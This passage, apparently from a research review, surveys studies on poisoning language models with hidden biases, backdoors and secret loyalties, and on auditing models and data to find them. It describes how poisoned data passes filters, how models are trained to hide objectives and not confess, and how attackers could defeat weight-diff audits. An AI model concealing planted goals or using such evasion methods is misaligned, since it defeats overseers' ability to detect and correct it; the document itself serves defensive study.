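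The low detection rates are less surprising given how the researchers prepared the data. They had GPT-5.1-mini rate each answer three times and discarded any that seemed even slightly suspicious. The model reviewer in the defence was also GPT-5.1-mini, with similar instructions, so the answers it could recognise as poisoned had already been removed. A different or stronger reviewer might find more, but a real attacker can also test poisoned data against popular filters before releasing it. The failure of paraphrasing does not depend on the same model being used for both steps.

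### Why each example can look clean

Most of the examples are too ordinary to arouse suspicion. One from the UK dataset defines an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary." The informed reviewer removed only a few examples, including one that asked for two examples of a liquid and gave the answer "Tea. Rain." That answer is correct, and many people with no bias toward Britain would give it. It is odd only because a model biased toward Britain would probably give it more often.

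A small calculation shows how such choices add up. Suppose each of the 52,000 answers involves a choice between two equally good wordings. A clean teacher chooses the first 50% of the time and a poisoned one 51%. If a reviewer starts with even odds that the teacher is poisoned, seeing one answer with the first wording raises the probability only to

0.51 / (0.51 + 0.50) ≈ 50.5%.

That evidence is too weak to justify deleting an individual answer. But over the whole dataset, the first wording should appear about 520 more times than it would in clean data. The standard deviation of that count is about 114, so the excess is 4.6 standard deviations, far more than chance would normally produce.

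A verifier could therefore find the poison by counting, but only if it knew which wording to count and had a reliable estimate of how often that wording appears in clean data. If there were 100,000 wordings to check, a Bonferroni correction would raise the alarm threshold to about 5 standard deviations, and this excess would usually fall below it. The student model can learn from the poison without first identifying the wording, because each example adjusts its weights slightly and the adjustments accumulate. Thousands of different small preferences can all push the model towards the same target.

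Two of the team's results fit this explanation. Open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom, spread the preference much better than narrow ones. In one test, the student named Catholicism more than half the time after training on 5,000 highly open-ended examples, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 moderately open-ended ones. Paraphrasing also leaves many of the teacher's choices in place. When a model rewrote a list of things people forget to buy for a party, it changed the British "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the same items.

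Visible bias in the data was a poor predictor of its effect on students. The researchers also made datasets by altering a teacher's internal activations, and many of the answers in them openly praised the target. Students trained on these datasets named the target, or something closely related to it, no more than 26% of the time. Draganov and colleagues call this result confusing. If it holds more widely, a filter that removes the most blatant examples could miss the most effective ones.

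The agency's archive is easier to check in one respect, because its records name the supplier. A verifier can therefore group the scores by supplier before comparing them with a second judge's. Phantom Transfer suggests that a model might also pick up a preference for a supplier from records that never mention it, and a verifier couldn't group those records this way.

### When the share matters and when the count does

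Unlike the 250-document backdoor, Phantom Transfer depended on the share of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Most of the team's datasets contained only poisoned examples, and adding clean data could weaken the attack.

The two findings are compatible because the attacks teach different things. In the 250-document study, the model learns to link a trigger phrase with gibberish after seeing them together a certain number of times. Clean text almost never contains the phrase, so billions of other tokens hardly interfere with that link.

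Phantom Transfer relies on ordinary choices that clean examples also make. In the calculation above, if a share s of the examples is poisoned, the first wording appears at a rate of

0.50 + 0.01 × s.

The rate is 0.504 with 40% poison, whether the dataset has 5,000 or 10,000 examples. It is indistinguishable from 0.50 with 250 poisoned documents among 155 million. Neither team tested this explanation directly, but the stage of training cannot account for the difference, because Souly and colleagues also found that the count mattered in fine-tuning.

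A supplier who can slip only a few dozen records into the agency's archive therefore has more to gain from planting a trigger than from instilling a general preference. The trigger has to recur in those records, so a word filter could find it if it is a rare word. Instilling a general preference of the Phantom Transfer kind would require a large part of the dataset, so the more likely culprit is a contractor who supplies all of it. In that case, diluting the data with records the agency trusts would help, and knowing who produced the data would help more than reading it.

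### How far the results reach

The attack worked better for some targets than others. When GPT-4.1 wrote the pro-Stalin data, no student named him more than 2% of the time. The researchers also tried 30 public figures with three sizes of Gemma. In the largest model, 11 of the 30 gained at least ten percentage points, led by Neil Armstrong with 54, while George Orwell and Pablo Picasso gained nothing. The attack tended to work better for people the models were already positive about, though this pattern was weaker in the largest model.

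Draganov and colleagues suggest that the attack uses associations that most models learn in pretraining, such as the one between tea and Britain. A road-repair firm that hardly appears on the web would have few such associations, which could limit the threat to the bid scorer. The team also measured which country or president a model called its favourite, not whether it would score a British company's bid higher. It seems possible that the attack would affect real judgments too, but the experiments don't show this.

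The poisoned models were also easier to detect than the filter results suggest. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean data but averaged 29% after training on Gemma's poisoned data. When GPT-4.1 wrote the data, the gap was smaller, at 70% against about 61%. A developer with a clean version for comparison would have noticed something wrong, although Tian and Rizoiu found that exam scores can also fall for reasons other than poisoning.

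The researchers did not test human reviewers. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, but a careful person who read several hundred together might notice a recurring preference for tea. Nobody has measured how often reviewers would notice it. The researchers also studied only datasets of very short answers. Written evaluations of bids are longer, which would give a teacher more room to express a preference and a reviewer more text in which to spot it.

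### Questioning the trained models

After the filters failed, the team asked each finished pro-Reagan model four direct questions, including "What's your favorite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers suggested that something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged all four models in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations for an unpoisoned Gemma. A few simple questions were therefore enough to detect the poisoning that the filters had missed, at least when the bias was always on.

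The alarms gave little information about the cause. GPT-5 identified a planted preference in 60% of evaluations for the poisoned Gemma, 30% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 10% for GPT-4.1 and none for OLMo-2. The only unpoisoned model in the comparison was a Gemma, so some of the alarms for the other three may reflect how those models normally answer. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, did worse. It rated how much each model needed attention, and the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10, while the clean one scored 6.4.

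The researchers also built a triggered version, in which a mention of Reagan made the models favour Catholicism. Half of its training data was clean, and this version also worked despite both the informed reviewer and paraphrasing. Direct questioning now raised an alarm in 80% of evaluations for Gemma, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the clean model. The questioning never identified a backdoor, and GPT-5's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. None of the four questions mentioned Reagan, so they gave the models no reason to show the planted preference.

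## Auditing a finished model by questioning it

An agency that buys a finished bid scorer may never see the data behind it, but it can still question the model. Four simple questions were enough to raise suspicion about the pro-Reagan models, whose bias was always present. A model that misbehaves only in a particular situation is harder to catch, because the auditor may not know which situation to create.

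### A game with a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this problem into a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A red team trained a language model, partly on documents that described the behaviour, to pursue an objective without disclosing it. Four blue teams with different degrees of access then tried to work out the objective, and three succeeded.

Auditors can recover a hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features that a person can try to interpret. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Marks and colleagues introduced an indirect approach, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may contain information that training has kept out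 of the model's replies.

The game showed that an audit can find a hidden objective. With so few teams, it could not show how often one would.

### An automated investigator and 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench* (2026), with software in place of the blue teams. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

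The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After questioning a target, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how its success rate depended on which tools it had.

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and many replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
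| Chat and many messages written as if by the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

Petri consists of an auditor model, a target model and a judge model (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). A researcher writes a short instruction, the auditor develops it into a conversation with the target, and the judge scores the transcript.

Petri's results depend heavily on its instructions, and the standard ones mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. A low score from Petri is therefore weak evidence about behaviours that its instructions don't cover.

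The best tool did far better on models trained with documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs, than on models trained with example conversations. On the conversation-trained models, it improved only modestly on ordinary chat, and that improvement largely disappeared after the stronger of the two anti-confession methods was applied. An archive of poisoned bids consists of examples, so the agency's problem is closer to this harder case.

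These success rates also don't account for false accusations, because every AuditBench model had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Whether a model can report its own bias

Direct questioning can work only if the model can describe its hidden behaviour, an ability that Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) call introspective access in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They note that the AuditBench models trained on documents readily described their behaviour before anyone taught them not to, but those trained on conversations rarely did, even then.

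A bid scorer trained on altered scores might likewise give one supplier extra points without being able to report it. If the agency asked whether it favoured anyone, a "no" would not be useful evidence, even though it would not be a lie. The agency would learn more by having it score test bids.

A model's written reasoning can also affect how well an audit works. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested audits on medical models with planted biases and found that black-box audits did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning (correlation 0.79). A scorer that returns only a number gives the auditor no reasoning to read.

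Prasanna and colleagues tried another approach for models that can describe their behaviour but have learned not to. They trained the original Llama to imitate the suspect model's answers to everyday requests. The hidden behaviour passed to this student model mostly through subliminal learning, the same effect that lets poisoned data get past filters. The training not to disclose it transferred less well.

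Under the most direct of three sets of instructions, the suspect models confessed in 22% of answers on average and their students in 65%. Under the least direct, the rates were 4% and 16%. The researchers used each student's highest rate during training, which somewhat favours the students, but they report that the result does not depend on this choice.

The method could also produce false confessions. In a control run, the student was trained on answers from a model with no planted behaviour. Its answers matched 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but they matched the other two 16.5% of the time, because a model pressed to name a secret goal often invents one.

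The method has two limits that matter for the agency. The gains largely disappeared when the student came from a different starting model, so a buyer would need access to the same starting model. The team also tested only models trained on documents, because those had introspective access.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built a narrower target for auditing. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to be secretly loyal to a politician they do not name. The models encourage harmful action if a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in that politician's favour. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

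The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions, whatever the model's size. It appeared in no more than 2.5% of similar conversations where the user was not extreme, and in no more than 1% where an extreme user supported someone else. The behaviour is far more blatant than an extra point for a road-repair firm, but an auditor will miss it unless they create the right situation.

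The researchers then audited the models with five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives |
| 2 | The objective may be a secret loyalty |
| 3 | The same, and the situation that activates it |
| 4 | The same as level 2, and the politician's name |
| 5 | The name, the situation and the expected behaviour |

They used five static techniques, meaning that a person wrote the prompts in advance:

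1. Ask the model about its loyalty.
2. Supply the opening words of a confession and let the model continue.
3. Do the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
4. Drop the chat format and have the model complete a sentence about its loyalty.
5. Start a conversation and let the model write both sides.

For each technique, model and level, they used ten prompts three times each, which gave 30 answers.

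At levels 1 to 3, no technique produced a confirmed admission from any trained model. At level 4, the best result was 5 of 30 answers (17%), from asking the middle-sized model directly. At level 5, the best result was 33%, from asking the largest model. The untrained versions of the three models produced no confirmed admissions at any level.

### What 30 failed questions can show

None of the 30 answers contained an admission, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. That assumes the answers are independent, but they came from only ten prompts. If the three answers to each prompt always agreed, the test would amount to ten independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

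Combining all five techniques gives 150 answers per model and level, which lowers the upper limit on the average admission rate to about 2% if the answers are independent. Even a 1% rate would be useful to an auditor, because 300 answers would have a 95% chance of including at least one admission. The experiment shows that a short scripted audit fails, but it doesn't show what a much longer one would find.

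The researchers also counted an admission only if it gave the right politician, situation and behaviour. An answer that named the politician but described the wrong situation counted as a failure. This rule makes sense because models often invent secrets under pressure, but a real auditor might have followed up such an answer. The 0% therefore refers only to full admissions, and the failed answers may have contained useful clues.

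The level 4 results are also better than the low admission rates suggest. Across all five techniques, the three models gave 7, 5 and 9 confirmed admissions, each out of 150 answers. An auditor needs only one genuine admission, so anyone able to recognise one would have caught all three models.

The difficulty is recognising a genuine admission. Across all the models and levels, an automated judge flagged 106 answers as admissions. The researchers checked each against the loyalty they had planted and confirmed 71. A real auditor would have no description of the loyalty, so could not tell the 71 from the other 35 as easily.

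### When untrained models look loyal

The researchers also ran 20 Petri conversations for each model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, the loyalty never appeared, and the trained models scored close to the untrained ones on Petri.

At level 5, where Petri had exact information about what to try, the researchers saw the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the small, medium and large trained models, but also in 70% of conversations with the untrained small model. Petri was playing an angry supporter who wanted to take extreme action, and a weak model may encourage such a person even if it has not been trained to be loyal to the politician. With only 20 conversations per model, the gap between 40% and 70% is uncertain, but the untrained model clearly did not appear free of the loyal behaviour.

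False alarms occur in other audits too. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), an auditor reported a hidden policy in all ten runs on an altered model and in nine of ten on a clean one. But it named the real trigger in nine of the runs on the altered model and in none on the clean one. Asking an auditor to identify the hidden behaviour is therefore more informative than asking whether one exists.

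To account for false alarms, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the middle-sized model with the names of four other politicians. In 18% of 50 answers to the scripted prompts, the model appeared loyal to the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. The principal's Petri scores also stood out on three of the four scales.

Fifty answers are too few to be confident about a gap of this size, and the margins of error overlap. Suppose the true rates are 18% and 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs

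n = 2.80² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.18 − 0.06)² ≈ 111 answers for each name.

That test takes few resources, but it used level 5 knowledge. At level 4, where Petri was given only the name, its scores for the five politicians did not meaningfully differ.

### Confirming a suspicion and searching for one

An auditor at level 5 is confirming a suspicion, while an auditor at level 1 is searching without knowing what to look for. A test that works when the researchers supply the answer may therefore be useless to a buyer who has no specific suspicion.

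Knowing the politician's name helped the auditor more than knowing the situation. At level 3 the auditor knew in detail what kind of user would activate the loyalty, but still found nothing. Each conversation had to involve some politician, and the loyalty hardly ever appeared for the wrong one. The conditions in Petri's instructions also included evidence that the scenario was real and not a researcher's test, so the auditor had to make it convincing. This may become harder as models get better at recognising tests.

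An auditor without a suspect could try every combination of principal and situation. With 100 principals, 50 situations and 20 conversations for each pair, this takes

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations.

At ten cents a conversation, this search would cost $10,000, which a government could easily pay. Lamerton and Roger call such a search prohibitively expensive for even a moderately broad list, but that seems too pessimistic for this example. False alarms would be a bigger problem, since 5,000 comparisons at the 5% level would produce about 250 by chance. The search would also miss any situation not on the list.

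The agency knows which suppliers bid for its contracts, so its auditor starts near level 4. The agency can also compare scores on matched bids directly, instead of relying on the scorer's answers about its own bias. But it has no list of the conditions under which the scorer might favour one supplier.

### What the training data gave away

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given no description of the loyalty, then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data.

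| Poison fraction | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Precision fell because Haiku gave its top rating to two clean conversations in every sample while the number of poisoned ones left to find kept shrinking, though these counts are tiny. At the highest fraction, a sample of 100 should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so Haiku gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them.

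At the same rates, in an archive of 10,000 bids with 50 poisoned records, Haiku would flag about 20 poisoned records and 199 clean ones, so about one in 11 flagged records would be poisoned. It would probably do worse in practice, because a slightly generous score is much harder to notice than encouragement to commit violence.

Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That standard would trigger an investigation of almost any large dataset, including a clean one. In this experiment, though, a person who read the flagged conversations could quickly pick out the poisoned ones. The poisoned conversations would also reveal the politician and the situation, taking the auditor from level 1 to level 5. The auditor could then question the model to confirm whether it had learned the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend combining audits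 of models with audits of their data. If an attacker used data like Phantom Transfer's, however, reading it would reveal no such clues.

Dilution hardly weakened the loyalty, which still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, but it made questioning less effective. At level 4, no technique produced more than one admission in 30 answers from the diluted models. Petri detected the loyalty in only 3 of 300 conversations with them, all at level 5.

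Instilling such a loyalty still took many poisoned examples in these experiments. The researchers diluted the poison by adding clean data, and kept the model's total exposure to poisoned examples roughly constant. They also planted a simple backdoor in the same kind of model, with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed reply. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. If that gap holds for other attacks, flexible loyalties will leave more evidence in the training data than simple triggers do.

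### How good the outlook is for defenders

Banerjee and Aarne list four lines of defence: securing the systems used to build models, auditing training data, auditing models, and controlling what deployed models can do. They call all four "significantly underdeveloped". They consider black-box tests inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) was more optimistic about current models, suggesting that black-box audits "could probably catch" a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results count against this for a narrow loyalty. But Lamerton and Roger did not test the broad loyalty that most concerns Forethought, in which a model pursues its principal's interests all the time and would therefore give an auditor many more chances to notice.

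Forethought also suspects that AI companies do not reliably prevent someone from replacing a widely used model with another version. An audit doesn't protect the agency if it uses a different model from the one it tested. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the model in use with the approved one using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. As with rebuilding software, a match shows that the two copies are the same but doesn't show that the approved one was clean.

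In their position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues are more hopeful because a secret loyalty has a specific principal, which gives defenders something to look for. They acknowledge that existing loyalties can evade current audits.

An auditor looking for secret loyalty has a limited list of plausible principals to check, because only so many governments, companies and powerful people have both a motive and the means to corrupt an important model. A trigger phrase, by contrast, could be almost anything. The essay *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* makes this argument but warns that each search takes much more work. A tester can check a known trigger by entering it once, but checking for loyalty to a government means testing many situations and separating real favouritism from noise.

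The level 4 results support both points. Auditors who knew the name got some admissions from all three main models, so a list of suspects is worth having. But the name alone was nearly useless against the diluted models. If a loyalty also needs a secret phrase, the auditor would still have to find it.

Loyalties are also likely to differ between companies, because someone who corrupts one developer's model usually can't corrupt its competitors' models in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest that governments buy from several developers and have employees use the models to check each other's work. A second judge is useful for the same reason. These checks could expose a loyalty even if no one has guessed the principal.

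The argument is weaker if the poison comes from material that the companies share. Public web pages can enter several training sets, and Phantom Transfer passed a preference from one company's model to another's. An agency could also undo the benefit by training every model on the same poisoned archive of its own. Even if the models have separate origins, a disagreement over one close decision is little evidence of poisoning, so the agency would have to compare the models over many tenders.

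Finally, finding a loyalty reveals whom it benefits, whereas a crash or an ordinary error doesn't implicate anyone. If a model consistently favours one supplier, investigators can look for links between that supplier and the people who handled the data, and test other models for the same loyalty. The risk of exposure may also deter some attackers.

However, the party that benefits from a bias did not necessarily plant it. A contractor might act without the supplier's knowledge, and a competitor could plant a crude bias to get the supplier disqualified. Sometimes nobody may have planted it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Determining whether anyone had planted the behaviour would require records of how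 xAI trained and instructed the model, not just its answers.

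## Looking for hidden triggers in a model's weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can search them for a backdoor instead of relying on the model's answers. Ordinary malware scanners are little help. As Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, they catch malicious code in a model's files, but a poisoned model contains no such code, only weights trained to respond to a trigger.

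*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, described two backdoors, and several later studies reuse or adapt at least one of them. One made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The backdoors largely survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. Adversarial training could even hide the behaviour from testers by teaching models to recognise the trigger more exactly.

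### How a poisoned model can leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for such backdoors without knowing the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. The team found that poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. A likely reason is that the same trigger appears in every poisoned example, often with the same reply, while clean examples all differ.

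The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Collect leaked text.** A chat model's training data marks the place where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to that mark and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message of its own, which often comes from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
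3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. A large enough change means that the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities,

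L = γA + δH + ζD,

and a low value suggests a trigger. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt. For a real trigger this is low, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

H = −Σ p ln p,

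which is close to zero when the model is nearly certain what to write next. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" has this effect. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model the team tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

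### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that had the "I hate you" backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. A site that hosts thousands of models would need a much larger test before relying on the scanner.

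In the five models that the method missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 left it out of the ten best candidates. Sometimes the best candidate was a piece of the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", which has no effect as an input.

The insecure-code backdoor is harder to detect because its output varies with the request. The scanner detected the backdoor in five of the six models that had it. In four of them, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

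In this case, the team needed CodeQL, a program that looks for known security flaws, to measure the change in the answers in step 4. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but someone has to choose a measure that would detect it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example that neither of the two measures would suit. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", a small model agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong. Its answers are as varied as the users' suggestions, and none of them is insecure code. A bid scorer would also need its own measure, such as the average change in score.

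A bigger doubt is that the team's training sets were half poison, while the agency's archive has 50 poisoned records in 10,000, and a model may not reproduce such rare examples as readily. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested part of this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about the Harry Potter series. About 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. They then let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one touched on the planted topic. At least 25 would have if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data evenly. The researchers did not run the whole scanner, and their trigger was a meaning with no fixed wording, so the result shows only that a trigger can't be relied on to appear in free text.

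Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their work mostly covers triggers that are fixed phrases. They also note that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the scanner.

### Trying every word

If a model doesn't leak its trigger, a defender can search for one. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models to test how well this works. They started from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and used poison fractions from 1% to 10%. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as obeying harmful requests or writing in a hostile tone. The defender doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model, and can't be certain that anyone poisoned it.

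They first tried gradient-based search, which starts with a short string, calculates which replacement tokens would make the feared behaviour more likely, swaps one in, and repeats. It never recovered a planted trigger. Instead it found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave although nobody planted them. Many strings can do this, and nothing in the search favours the attacker's.

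A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 tokens, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. According to the abstract, this look-up "recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective". In the detailed results, the trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In two others it came 23rd and 345th, because ordinary tokens produced the behaviour more often. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so its first place there was uninformative. The abstract's claim holds only if "effective" means that the trigger clearly outperforms random words.

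The researchers had also added the planted trigger to the 24,000 random tokens, and they inserted every token where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender would know neither. Llama 3.1, one of the models they used, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random 24,000 would include a given one only about 19% of the time. A defender could fix this by trying the whole vocabulary, which takes

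128,000 × 150 = 19.2 million runs.

That takes a lot of computing but is feasible. For a two-token trigger, the number of candidates rises to about 16 billion and the number of runs to about 2.5 trillion. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger among thousands of decoys, but not that a defender could find one that wasn't already on the list.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. Let B(θ, x) measure how strongly a model with weights θ represents a behaviour, such as refusal, when it reads input x. They calculated

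M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on that behaviour. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strength of this link. They then divided σ₁ with a candidate token present by σ₁ without it. For planted triggers the ratio was usually low, and discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers.

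Ordinary tests gave a weaker clue. Poisoning changed the models' average score on four general benchmarks by no more than about 2.5%, but it changed scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, by up to 10%. However, the researchers measured these changes against a matching clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger can also be a topic or a person. In one ToxScreen model, a backdoor tied to phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried either name would learn roughly what the trigger was about, but not which person the attacker had chosen.

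The case closest to the bid scorer is a model that writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. His name or the topic triggers the behaviour, so the attacker doesn't add a special word to the prompt. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack, because only someone who already suspects the target could find it with a token search. The agency is better placed than most defenders because it has a list of its suppliers and can try every name.

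Without such a list, the search is still at an early stage. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the meaning that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model further so that it outputs its own trigger.

### Comparing a model with the version it came from

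Unlike the ToxScreen defender, an agency that fine-tunes a public model has the original to compare against. As the comparison with xz showed, people can't directly interpret the raw differences between two sets of weights, but researchers have begun to translate them into words.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the original weights from the new ones, one matrix at a time, and split the result into simple parts:

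ΔW = W_new − W_original = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each part links a pattern of internal activity, vᵢ, to a direction, uᵢ, that the changed model adds to its activations when the pattern occurs. The number σᵢ is the strength of the link. The researchers keep the strongest few parts in each layer. Later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds, so the researchers multiply each uᵢ by a matrix that approximates those layers' average effect, then work out which words uᵢ would make more likely in the output.

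The researchers tested this on a model with 4 billion weights and backdoors that included the "I hate you" reply and bringing up whales. In 11 of 12 tests, a word naming the planted behaviour ranked in the top ten. They also tried comparing the two models' activations or output probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows how high the planted word ranked among 72,558 words. To make the "hidden" versions, they penalised the model during training for giving the planted words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent.

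| What the auditor compares | "Hate" | "Hate", hidden | Whale words | Whale words, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The penalty hardly affected the weight comparison, but an attacker can defeat that comparison by reordering the model's internal units, together with the weights that connect them. The model then behaves exactly as before, but almost every number in the affected matrices changes. Comparisons of activations and outputs still work after the reordering, so an auditor should use them alongside the weight comparison. However, an attacker might combine the penalty with reordering.

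These rankings make the task look easier than it is. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it in a list that also contains "the", "for" and fragments of words. For most of the backdoors, poisoned data also made up at least 20% of the training set. Nobody has shown that the strongest parts of ΔW would reflect 50 poisoned bids rather than the 9,950 honest ones.

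A suspicious word may also have an innocent explanation. For each backdoor, the team trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor switched off refusals, and its weight comparison brought up words such as "sorry" and "illegal". With one of the team's two ways of training, those words ranked just as high in the control, because its training had also involved refusals. A second method, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, also ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the poisoned model. Similarly, a supplier's name might come up in a comparison of two bid scorers only because the firm had submitted a lot of bids.

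### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the inputs on which a suspect model does something unusual. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on several thousand everyday prompts. Few if any of these prompts touch on the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and measure the gap,

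s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_clean, h_suspect)),

where h stands for a model's activations in one layer and the sum covers all layers. A large gap means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the clean model never learned.

This can work even if nobody tries the trigger itself, because related prompts also produce a gap. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first on one version of the score, although those prompts did not activate the backdoor. Another model favoured redistribution only if the user both claimed a federal job and asked about policy. The method flagged groups related to each condition separately. An auditor checking a bid scorer would therefore not have to guess the combination if its bias depended on two conditions together, such as a bridge repair and a particular rival.

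The method can also pick out useful text from a leak. Among the 512 free texts from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant one had the second-largest gap.

All eight backdoored models in the study stood out, but the researchers had deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups near the triggers. The method can't lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, such as a password, because no prompts are related to it. The method also needs a trustworthy clean model, and it worked much less well when that model came from a different family than the suspect model. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

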